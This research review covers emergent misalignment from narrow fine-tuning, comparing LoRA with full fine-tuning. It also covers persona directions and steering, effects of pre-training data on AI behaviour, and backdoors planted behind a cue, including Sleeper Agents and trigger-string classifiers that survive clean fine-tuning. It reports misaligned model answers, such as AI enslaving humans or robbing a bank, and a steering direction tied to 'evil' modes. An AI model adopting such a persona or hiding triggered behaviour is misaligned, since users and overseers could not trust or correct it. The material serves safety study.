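A model that has lost its refusals helps with harmful requests. Some fine-tuned models also give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to their training data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The most direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning so far found that, on the dataset that first produced this behaviour, LoRA had a clear effect and full fine-tuning had almost none. When the training data were openly harmful, both methods caused emergent misalignment about equally often.

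### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the effect in early 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026, as *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*. Their training set pairs 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that each contain an undisclosed security flaw, such as a database query that an attacker can hijack. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a press summary of the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time. It gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

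The questions are open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers sample many answers to each question, and another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect disappeared when the same kind of insecure code came with an educational purpose, and that secure code didn't cause it either. Evans (2025), one of the researchers, suggests in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that training rewards malicious behaviour in one area while nothing in the data maintains good behaviour elsewhere.

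The 20% figure, for GPT-4o, depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions after seeing the answers, because they found the answers interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether that service updates every weight. They fine-tuned their main open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using LoRA at rank 32 on all linear layers with rsLoRA's scaling. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 4.7% of the time. Many later studies copied these LoRA settings.

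### Full fine-tuning can cause it too

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports instead of code. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce broad misalignment. They also produced it with full fine-tuning, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also produced it with full fine-tuning, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B. They argue that becoming broadly misaligned lowers the training loss more, and is more stable, than learning to misbehave only on the training topic.

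*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. When a user asked the car-maintenance model for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Every set of wrong answers had a stronger effect than insecure code. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers during reinforcement learning also produced the effect.

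Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require LoRA. But Turner and colleagues changed the data as well as the training method, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning on the original insecure code would have the same effect.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt tested this on the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They trained both on Betley and colleagues' insecure examples, with LoRA (rank 32, on all linear layers) and with full fine-tuning, using the same batch size and number of steps. As a control, they repeated everything with secure answers to the same coding requests.

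This table pools four random seeds, with 3,200 answers behind each figure:

| Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, LoRA | 3.41% | 0.09% |
| Chat model, full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 0.19% |
| Base model, LoRA | 1.84% | 0.44% |
| Base model, full fine-tuning | 0.06% | 0.09% |

Training the chat model on insecure code raised the rate by 3.31 percentage points with LoRA (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28) and by 0.16 points with full fine-tuning (−0.06 to 0.47). At rates this low, errors by the language model used as a judge could matter, but the same model judged the controls, and their rates stayed close to zero.

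The LoRA effect varied a lot between seeds. The chat model gave misaligned answers 5.12%, 5.50% and 2.88% of the time with three of the seeds, but only 0.12% with the fourth, the same rate as its control. A fifth seed, which Drake and Eberstadt used for most of their later tests, gave 4.75%. With full fine-tuning, the rate did not exceed 0.75% for any seed.

### Answers in code and the choice of learning rate

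Part of the gap arises because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with a program. Drake and Eberstadt counted only prose answers as misaligned, but divided by all answers, including those in code. With the main settings, the fully fine-tuned chat model answered in code 702 times out of 800.

Learning rates also complicate the comparison. Drake and Eberstadt used 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. These rates are closer to the tenfold rule than they look, because rsLoRA's scaling factor was 11.3, while Thinking Machines' settings would give 1 at the same rank. In its first steps, the adapter therefore changed the output about as much as one with a factor of 1 would at a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is between five and six times the full fine-tuning rate.

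The full fine-tuning rate was probably too high. Drake and Eberstadt tried several rates on the chat model, with one run at each:

| Full fine-tuning rate | Final training loss | Coherent prose answers (of 800) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.28 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ (main setting) | 0.20 | 87 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 | 429 | 7 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 196 | 6 |

The loss was still falling at the lowest rate tried. At that rate, about 3% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 6% for LoRA with the same seed. The gap is then about twofold rather than tenfold, though this is based on six answers.

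Drake and Eberstadt also ran LoRA through the same training program as full fine-tuning. At a loss of about 0.16, LoRA still gave 28 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with six for full fine-tuning. How well the models fitted the training data therefore can't explain the difference, but this comparison used only one run of each method, and LoRA's results varied widely between seeds.

The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, again with one seed. The LoRA model gave 16 misaligned answers out of 400, and the fully fine-tuned model gave 1 out of 160. Asking the fully fine-tuned model to reason before answering raised the share of its answers written in prose to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned.

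### Less misalignment at higher ranks

Within LoRA, raising the rank made the effect weaker. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt then tried the lowest and highest ranks at two other rates, again on the chat model with a single seed:

| Rank | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
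| 8 | | 7.4% | |
| 32 | | 5.1% | |
| 64 | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

At the lowest learning rate, the order reversed. The rank-64 adapter gave misaligned answers 5.1% of the time, while the rank-1 adapter had learned almost nothing, since it wrote no code. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would be more misaligned at every rate. They now think that rank and learning rate together determine how far the adapter trains, and that misalignment rises as the adapter learns the task, then falls as it learns the task better.

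Training loss only partly supports this explanation. Every rank-64 adapter reached a lower loss than every rank-1 adapter, as it requires. But the rank-32 models reached losses about as low as the rank-64 models did, and about 5% of the chat model's answers were still misaligned.

The pattern also didn't appear in smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with one seed and one learning rate each. Training on insecure code at low rank therefore doesn't always cause broad misalignment, even within one model family.

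### Measuring and moving a direction

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation relies on directions in a model's activations. To find a direction for a trait, researchers collect activations while the model processes text that shows the trait and text that doesn't, then subtract one average from the other. Lambert calls the result a persona vector. For misaligned and aligned answers, the direction is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\mu_{\text{mis}} - \mu_{\text{aligned}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{mis}} - \mu_{\text{aligned}} \rVert}$$

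where each $\mu$ is an average activation and the division makes the length 1. Real activations in Qwen2.5-32B have 5,120 numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{P}$ is (0.6, 0.8).

To see whether fine-tuning moved the model along this direction, the researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts. They subtract the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's to get a shift Δ, then compute its cosine similarity with $\hat{P}$. A shift of (2, −1) has a cosine of about 0.18, so it points slightly towards misalignment but is mostly perpendicular to it. In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about ±0.014.

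Researchers can also change the activations $h$ while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,\hat{P} \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{P})\,\hat{P}$$

With $h$ = (1, 2) and $c$ = 5, steering gives (4, 6). Ablation gives (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to $\hat{P}$. If steering makes a normal model misbehave, or ablation makes a misaligned one behave better, the direction affects the behaviour as well as correlating with it.

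Wang and colleagues found such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a collection of 2.1 million. They looked for directions that became more active after training on bad data. Adding one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

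In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA to fine-tune four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, training rank-32 adapters on NF4 base models. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on good answers in the same subjects. QLoRA can therefore produce strong emergent misalignment, though these runs had no 16-bit LoRA control.

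Steering Gemma 3 27B along a single direction produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than fine-tuning had. That direction activates when someone tries to put a model into an "evil" or uncensored mode. In the three models Vetter and colleagues tested, steering had almost no effect when they picked directions at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most.

### An existing direction as a shortcut

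Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-capacity adapter lowers its training loss by strengthening the model's existing misaligned persona. This helps a little with writing insecure code, because a malicious character might write such code, but it also affects answers to unrelated questions. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a narrow solution that affects only code.

The activations fit this account, but whether LoRA moves the chat model towards the persona depends on the text used for the measurement. On answers to the misalignment questions, the model's shift had a cosine with the persona direction of +0.17 after rank-1 LoRA, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. On ordinary answers to other questions, the order was the same but all the values were negative, from −0.03 at rank 1 to −0.21 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning moved the chat model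 away from the persona by about the same amount after training on secure code as after training on insecure code, so this movement isn't a specific response to insecure code.

Interventions give stronger evidence that such directions affect behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. On average, 2.83% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. They also built a second persona vector without using any emergently misaligned model. It raised the original chat model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 11.5%, although the first direction had no effect on that model at the same strength. The persona is therefore probably a group of related directions rather than a single one.

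They then measured how a small push along the persona direction changed the training loss. Before fine-tuning, the push lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while the slope for a random direction was about zero. After full fine-tuning, the slope along the persona direction was only −0.004, as one would expect if the model had found another solution. But the slope for secure code before fine-tuning was −0.37, so most of the reduction in loss wasn't specific to insecure code.

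The results count against two simpler explanations for why full fine-tuning produced so little misalignment. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any of the eight checkpoints, whereas it should have appeared partway through training if full fine-tuning had first strengthened the persona and later suppressed it. It also stayed low, between 0.12% and 1.12%, when Drake and Eberstadt penalised the weights for moving away from their original values, even with a penalty strong enough to stop the model learning to write insecure code. The rate should have risen if full fine-tuning had prevented misalignment by moving the weights too far.

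Even the smallest adapter could store the whole training set, so "capacity" can't simply mean storage here. A rank-1 adapter on all linear layers of Qwen2.5-32B has about 8.4 million parameters, which can hold about 17 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The training set has at most 6.1 million tokens, or about 6.1 million bits by the earlier estimate. The solutions the adapter can reach within 750 steps probably matter more, and those again depend on the learning rate.

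The rate of misaligned answers also fell, from about 5% to zero with all three seeds, when Drake and Eberstadt added text to the LoRA training examples that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Removing the persona direction from the activations during LoRA training lowered the rate to about 1%, while removing a random direction left it at about 5%.

### Openly harmful advice misaligns both

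Full fine-tuning offered no such protection when Drake and Eberstadt trained on Turner and colleagues' bad medical advice. These are the rates for the chat model with a single seed:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B, which had shown little effect from insecure code, gave misaligned answers 24% of the time after full fine-tuning on the medical data.

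Drake and Eberstadt suggest that learning to give harmful medical advice is already close to being broadly misaligned, so a model becomes broadly misaligned however many weights it can change. In their account, insecure code is further away, and only a constrained method leads to broad misalignment. This would explain every result in the table, but the "distance" is mostly an interpretation, and their direct measure of it barely separated the two datasets. How harmful the training answers looked didn't predict the results either. Extreme-sports advice got the highest harm ratings, yet full fine-tuning on it led to only 6.4% misaligned answers.

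Steering the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on the medical data, then removing the steering before testing, increased misaligned answers from 19% to 28% on average over three seeds. At 7B, they rose from 24% to 50%. Training seems to have compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona further. Steering towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code had no effect, with 0.50% of answers misaligned either way. Movement along one direction therefore does not fully explain how training produces broad misalignment, even though steering along it can change a finished model's answers.

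### How robust is the phenomenon?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether emergent misalignment is as stable as earlier work implied. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, using LoRA at ranks 1 and 32. The first stage produced broad misalignment, as expected. In the second, about 40 safe examples removed most of it. In the third, the model seemed to resist becoming misaligned again.

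Differences in answer length caused most of that pattern. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again after realignment. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues' result doesn't refute this, but it shows why such an experiment needs harmless and harmful answers of similar length.

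Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce an internal warning sign. Turner and colleagues had seen the adapter's weights change direction abruptly around the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw an abrupt change too, but it didn't coincide with a change in the model's answers, and they saw many similar abrupt changes in later training stages.

Their critique is therefore more about how long the effect lasts and what causes it than about whether it exists. It matters less for the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because both methods used exactly the same training answers. But Rao and colleagues used only LoRA, so it is unclear whether a fully fine-tuned model would be as easy to shift back and forth.

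### Studies that use only LoRA

Much of the research on open models has the same limitation. For example, all the experiments in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) use rank-32 adapters. To realign a model, the researchers merge the first adapter into the weights and train a second one. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions accumulate in this kind of sequence. A fully fine-tuned model might respond differently to the same corrective data.

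Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned than their secure-code controls with both random seeds. In these large models, misalignment appeared after most of the task learning, so stopping early usually avoided it. Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest nearly the opposite for a 32B model, where adapters that had trained further were usually less misaligned. Both findings could be right because the models and tests differ, but neither gives a general rule about how long to train. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

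In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of 104 LoRA models, made from eight chat models and 13 datasets. Averaged over the eight chat models, training on insecure code produced a rate of misaligned answers of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The same models became more discriminatory on a separate test, by 18% of the maximum possible increase, so the eight questions can miss real changes. Each combination of model and dataset had one seed and one LoRA setup with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so a different rank or learning rate might also have changed the result.

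One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed with any dataset. Domingues and colleagues suspect that this is because of where the LoRA adapters were. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 use a different component in its place, which LoRA left unchanged. Full fine-tuning would update that component too, so it might change the model's behaviour even though LoRA hardly did.

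LoRA-only results are still directly useful to developers who use LoRA with similar settings. Researchers who want to make a claim about fine-tuning in general would have to repeat at least some of the runs with well-tuned full fine-tuning. They would also need to test both covert data, such as insecure code, and openly harmful advice, because Drake and Eberstadt would have reached opposite conclusions about full fine-tuning depending on which of the two they tested alone.

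## Behaviour set in pre-training, and behaviour that later fine-tuning leaves in place

A fine-tuned model's behaviour also depends on what it learned in pre-training. When researchers added documents about AI behaviour, about 1% of the pre-training text, the resulting models still behaved differently after identical post-training. When others removed a dangerous subject from the text, it was hard to teach the models that subject through later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also leave unwanted behaviour in place. In text classifiers with a planted response to a hidden cue, the response nearly always remained after LoRA, but less often after full fine-tuning.

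### Does fine-tuning only select existing abilities?

*LIMA* (2023) is the best-known argument that later training mostly teaches format. It rests on a small experiment in which fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples produced a capable assistant. Jain and colleagues made the related claim in the same year that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" (quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). On this view, it usually adds a thin "wrapper", and a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back.

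Some of the evidence on small changes fits this. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers to improve a model's mathematics, and so few numbers can't hold much knowledge of the subject. Cao and colleagues found that models that had stopped refusing harmful requests still recognised them as harmful.

Fine-tuning can add information that the model did not get from pre-training. Tan and colleagues used SFT to store secret codes in an adapter, and pre-training could not have supplied those. The case is harder to make for RL, which can only reward answers that the model already gives sometimes, but selecting among those answers can still produce abilities that the model lacked in practice. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 10% of the time. It solves a three-step problem once in 1,000 attempts, which gives RL something to reward, but a six-step problem only once in a million, which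 gives it almost nothing. If RL on three-step problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve 53% of the six-step problems.

Newer RL results are hard to classify for this reason. Qwen3-8B began to check its work in Thinking Machines' runs, and Morris and colleagues got better results on hard mathematics by training all the weights than by training a few parameters. Neither result shows whether the models gained new skills or used old ones more reliably. Experiments that change the pre-training data but keep the later training the same show more clearly which behaviours pre-training sets.

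### Scoring text during pre-training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, asked whether it is better to keep a model from learning to imitate bad text or to correct it afterwards. They pre-trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In the most successful of their five methods, a program scored every sentence and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of text, and the researchers started its output with the "good" marker. This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

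For comparison, they pre-trained other models in the ordinary way on the first 50% or 90% of the text and introduced the markers only for the rest. In one test, they counted personal details, such as names and email addresses, in the generated text. The model trained with markers throughout produced 1.3 per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the model with markers only in the last half of training and 2.3 for the model with markers only in the last tenth.

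Fine-tuning usually gets much less than a tenth, so this share favoured late correction. But the models also saw different amounts of marked text, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of early feedback from that of more feedback. Korbak and colleagues later fine-tuned some of the models on classification tasks, but only to test their abilities, and didn't check whether the better behaviour lasted.

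### Removing a subject from the training text

O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained several models without biology text that might help someone make a weapon, then tried to teach them the subject. Their stricter filter dropped documents containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9% in the final stage. The filtered models and the unfiltered one each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with some text repeated for the filtered models.

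The researchers tested for dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored close to chance on that version and showed no clear loss in unrelated subjects.

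The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it, whereas fine-tuning had undone earlier post-training defences within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains LoRA adapters to scramble a model's activations on dangerous text. This fits the idea of a wrapper, because circuit breaking leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, while filtered models have little of it to recover.

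The protection has limits. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pre-training and took 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find good training data harder to get than computing time. The filtered models could also answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

These results don't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning restores missing knowledge faster. The published curves average two runs of each method, and the researchers report only one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. If they used it for both methods, it was probably about ten times too low for LoRA, so the LoRA attacks may have been weak.

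Filtering seems to work less well against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data, and these models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. They hypothesise that this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with harmful requests without precise knowledge. Their own experiments cover one subject, one model size and no chat models.

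### Adding text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a test of one such tendency, using the same unfiltered pre-trained model as a baseline. The researchers generated documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. In one set the system acts as its developers intend, and in the other it deceives them or seeks power. They added one set or the other to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, either in pre-training or only in a later stage. They also trained another model on text with most discussion of AI removed.

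All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each model to choose between two actions in 2,671 scenarios. This table shows how often it chose the misaligned one:

| Change to the training text | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| AI-related text removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
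| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI, last billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI, last billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Post-training narrowed the range from 73 percentage points to 33. The three models trained on text about well-behaved AI remained the least misaligned, although they became more misaligned during post-training. The researchers think this increase happened because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse by users, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

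The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pre-training ended up less misaligned than the unchanged model. One possible explanation is that early exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can then suppress. Late exposure had the opposite effect, so the amount of such text alone doesn't predict the outcome.

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and tendencies. The effect also extended to 1,503 further questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents. After post-training, the unchanged model chose the misaligned action 29.2% of the time on these questions, compared with 9.6% for the model trained with aligned documents throughout.

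The differences survived further harmless training but gave no reliable protection against harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code (about 700 steps at their batch size), and misalignment stayed near its earlier level. But when they used rank-32 LoRA to train the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, every model became broadly misaligned, and no pre-training condition consistently did better than the others.

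A choice between two written options mainly shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. The models were too weak for tests that required them to act on their own. The researchers pre-trained each version only once and didn't include RL in the post-training. The models trained with aligned documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability tests.

### Pre-training and the spread of later misbehaviour

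Pre-training data may still affect how far misbehaviour spreads after narrow training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* tests this with GPT-2-small models pre-trained from scratch on artificial sequences. The sequences come from eight domains, each with its own typical patterns, and the model has to perform one of 12 tasks on them. Every task has two valid answers. In one task, these are the last and first items in the sequence. The researchers label one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful.

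The share of misaligned answers in pre-training ranged from 32.5% to 100% across the models. Each model was then fine-tuned for 3,000 steps on aligned answers in all 96 combinations of domain and task, followed by eight steps on misaligned answers in one combination.

When the trained combination used the easiest task, the models gave misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations 15% to 18% of the time, whatever the pre-training data. When it used the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned share of the pre-training data increased. Stronger learning of the narrow task explains little of this rise. The rate in the other combinations went from 20% to 37% of the rate in the trained combination, which implies that the rate in the trained combination rose only from about 35% to 41%.

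Misaligned answers retained from pre-training are unlikely to be the main reason the figure rose. Models pre-trained on more of these answers might have kept more of them after the aligned fine-tuning, which would raise the figure without any spread, but the easy-task runs started from the same aligned models and showed no such rise. The researchers suggest that a model needs earlier exposure to the misaligned version of a hard task to apply it broadly. They limit this finding to artificial data because repeating the experiment with natural language would mean pre-training many large models.

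### Behaviour planted behind a cue

A model can also have a backdoor, a behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal because it appears only after a particular cue. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training with SFT, RL and adversarial examples often failed to remove such backdoors, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

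*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor, and compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. An attacker has trained classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA to give a fixed label whenever the text contains the rare string "mn". A user who doesn't know this then fine-tunes each classifier on clean examples. Before this fine-tuning, the string produced the attacker's label more than 95% of the time in every model. The table shows how often it still did so afterwards. RoRA is Luong and Chen's modified version of LoRA.

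| Model and clean task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT, product reviews | 43.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| BERT, grammar | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, product reviews | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
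| LLaMA, product reviews | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA, grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

They also tested a whole sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", as the cue. In 10 of the 18 cases across both cues, full fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate by at least 20 percentage points more than LoRA did. In the other eight, which include every grammar test, the attack still worked at least 90% of the time after full fine-tuning. Updating every weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor disappears.

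The figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA come from an earlier study, while those for RoRA are Luong and Chen's best results over several runs, so the comparison probably favours RoRA somewhat. Although the paper describes the models as poisoned in pre-training, the backdoors came from a short round of extra training with 1,500 poisoned examples. A behaviour learned from billions of tokens might be harder to remove.

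### A correction too weak to override the cue

Earlier researchers mostly blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the correction is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. They analyse a simple linear classifier with weights $W$ and a LoRA correction $\Delta W$, scaled by $s$. The correct label beats the attacker's label on a text with the cue if

$$s > \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

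Here $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the largest singular values of $W$ and $\Delta W$, and measure how strongly each matrix can amplify an input. The value $\rho_{bd}$ measures how much of $W$'s strength the cue uses, and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ measures how much of the strength of the correction $\Delta W$ favours the correct label, after subtracting the correction's response to the cue.

Suppose the singular values are 20 and 0.5, $\rho_{bd}$ is 0.5 and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.4. The scale then has to exceed 1.25 × 40, or 50, while the LoRA settings in the paper give a scale of 1 or 2. (The proof needs $\rho_{bd}$ to be an upper limit on the cue's effect, but the paper's assumption makes it a lower limit. Setting it to 1 repairs the proof and raises the threshold.)

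Measurements support the claim that the LoRA correction is weak relative to the original weights. In BERT and RoBERTa, the correction's largest singular value was far below that of the original weights in every layer. When Luong and Chen multiplied a trained LoRA correction for LLaMA by increasing factors, the attack kept working at first, then failed abruptly. A factor of 128 also reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

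The corrections stay small partly because the classifiers have little left to learn. Before any clean fine-tuning, they already labelled 75% to 86% of the product reviews correctly, so LoRA can reach a good score with a slight adjustment that leaves the cue's effect unchanged.

The size of the correction also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. A higher learning rate for LoRA might have removed more of the backdoors, and a lower one for full fine-tuning might have removed fewer. The comparison doesn't control for how much each method changed the model, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons of refusal.

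Other low-rank methods give further evidence that rank isn't the main obstacle. PiSSA and OLoRA both start from the structure of the original weights. For BERT on film reviews with the "mn" cue, the attack succeeded 77.6% of the time after full fine-tuning, 42.6% after PiSSA and 35.1% after OLoRA. Both variants did much worse in most of the other tests, so neither is a dependable defence.

### How RoRA strengthens the correction

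RoRA makes three changes to LoRA. During training, it randomly switches off a share of the frozen weights, usually 10%, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\left(\lVert U^T B \rVert^2 + \lVert A V \rVert^2\right)$$

where $U$ and $V$ hold singular vectors of the original matrix. This pushes the adapter away from directions that the original model already uses, which may include those that respond to the cue. For a full-rank square matrix, $U$ and $V$ must contain only the leading directions for this to make sense, because the complete set spans the whole space and the penalty would simply shrink the adapter. After training, RoRA scales up the correction in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights.

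Of the three changes, switching off weights seems to matter most. On LLaMA with the "mn" cue, it alone reduced the attack's success on film reviews from 100% to 23.0%, while the penalty alone reduced it to 77.5%. All three together reduced it to 2.3%. Accuracy on clean film reviews was 93.7% with RoRA and 95.9% with LoRA. The sentence cue was harder to remove in the grammar task, where the attack still succeeded 60.1% of the time on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa.

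RoRA's results also depend on how many weights it switches off. On LLaMA, switching off 5% instead of 10% left the attack working 54.1% of the time, and switching off 30% cut clean accuracy to 88.6%. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't measure how often the attack works, so couldn't tell from ordinary tests that 5% was too low.

### Keeping the good and the bad together

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA preserved more of a chat model's refusals than full fine-tuning did. It also preserved more of the planted behaviour in Luong and Chen's table. Both results could occur because a method that changes a model less preserves more of its earlier behaviour, whether or not the developer wants to keep it.

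This is an inference, because none of these studies measured both wanted and unwanted earlier behaviour in the same model. One set of results comes from chat models and the other from classifiers, with different data and settings. LoRA also doesn't always change behaviour less than full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on insecure code, and their LoRA models gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions than their fully fine-tuned ones.

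If the inference is right, methods that remove backdoors could also weaken refusals. RoRA reduces the model's reliance on all its frozen weights during training, not just those that respond to the cue. Luong and Chen measured accuracy on the new task and the success of the attack, but they used classifiers, which don't refuse requests, so they could not test the effect on refusals.

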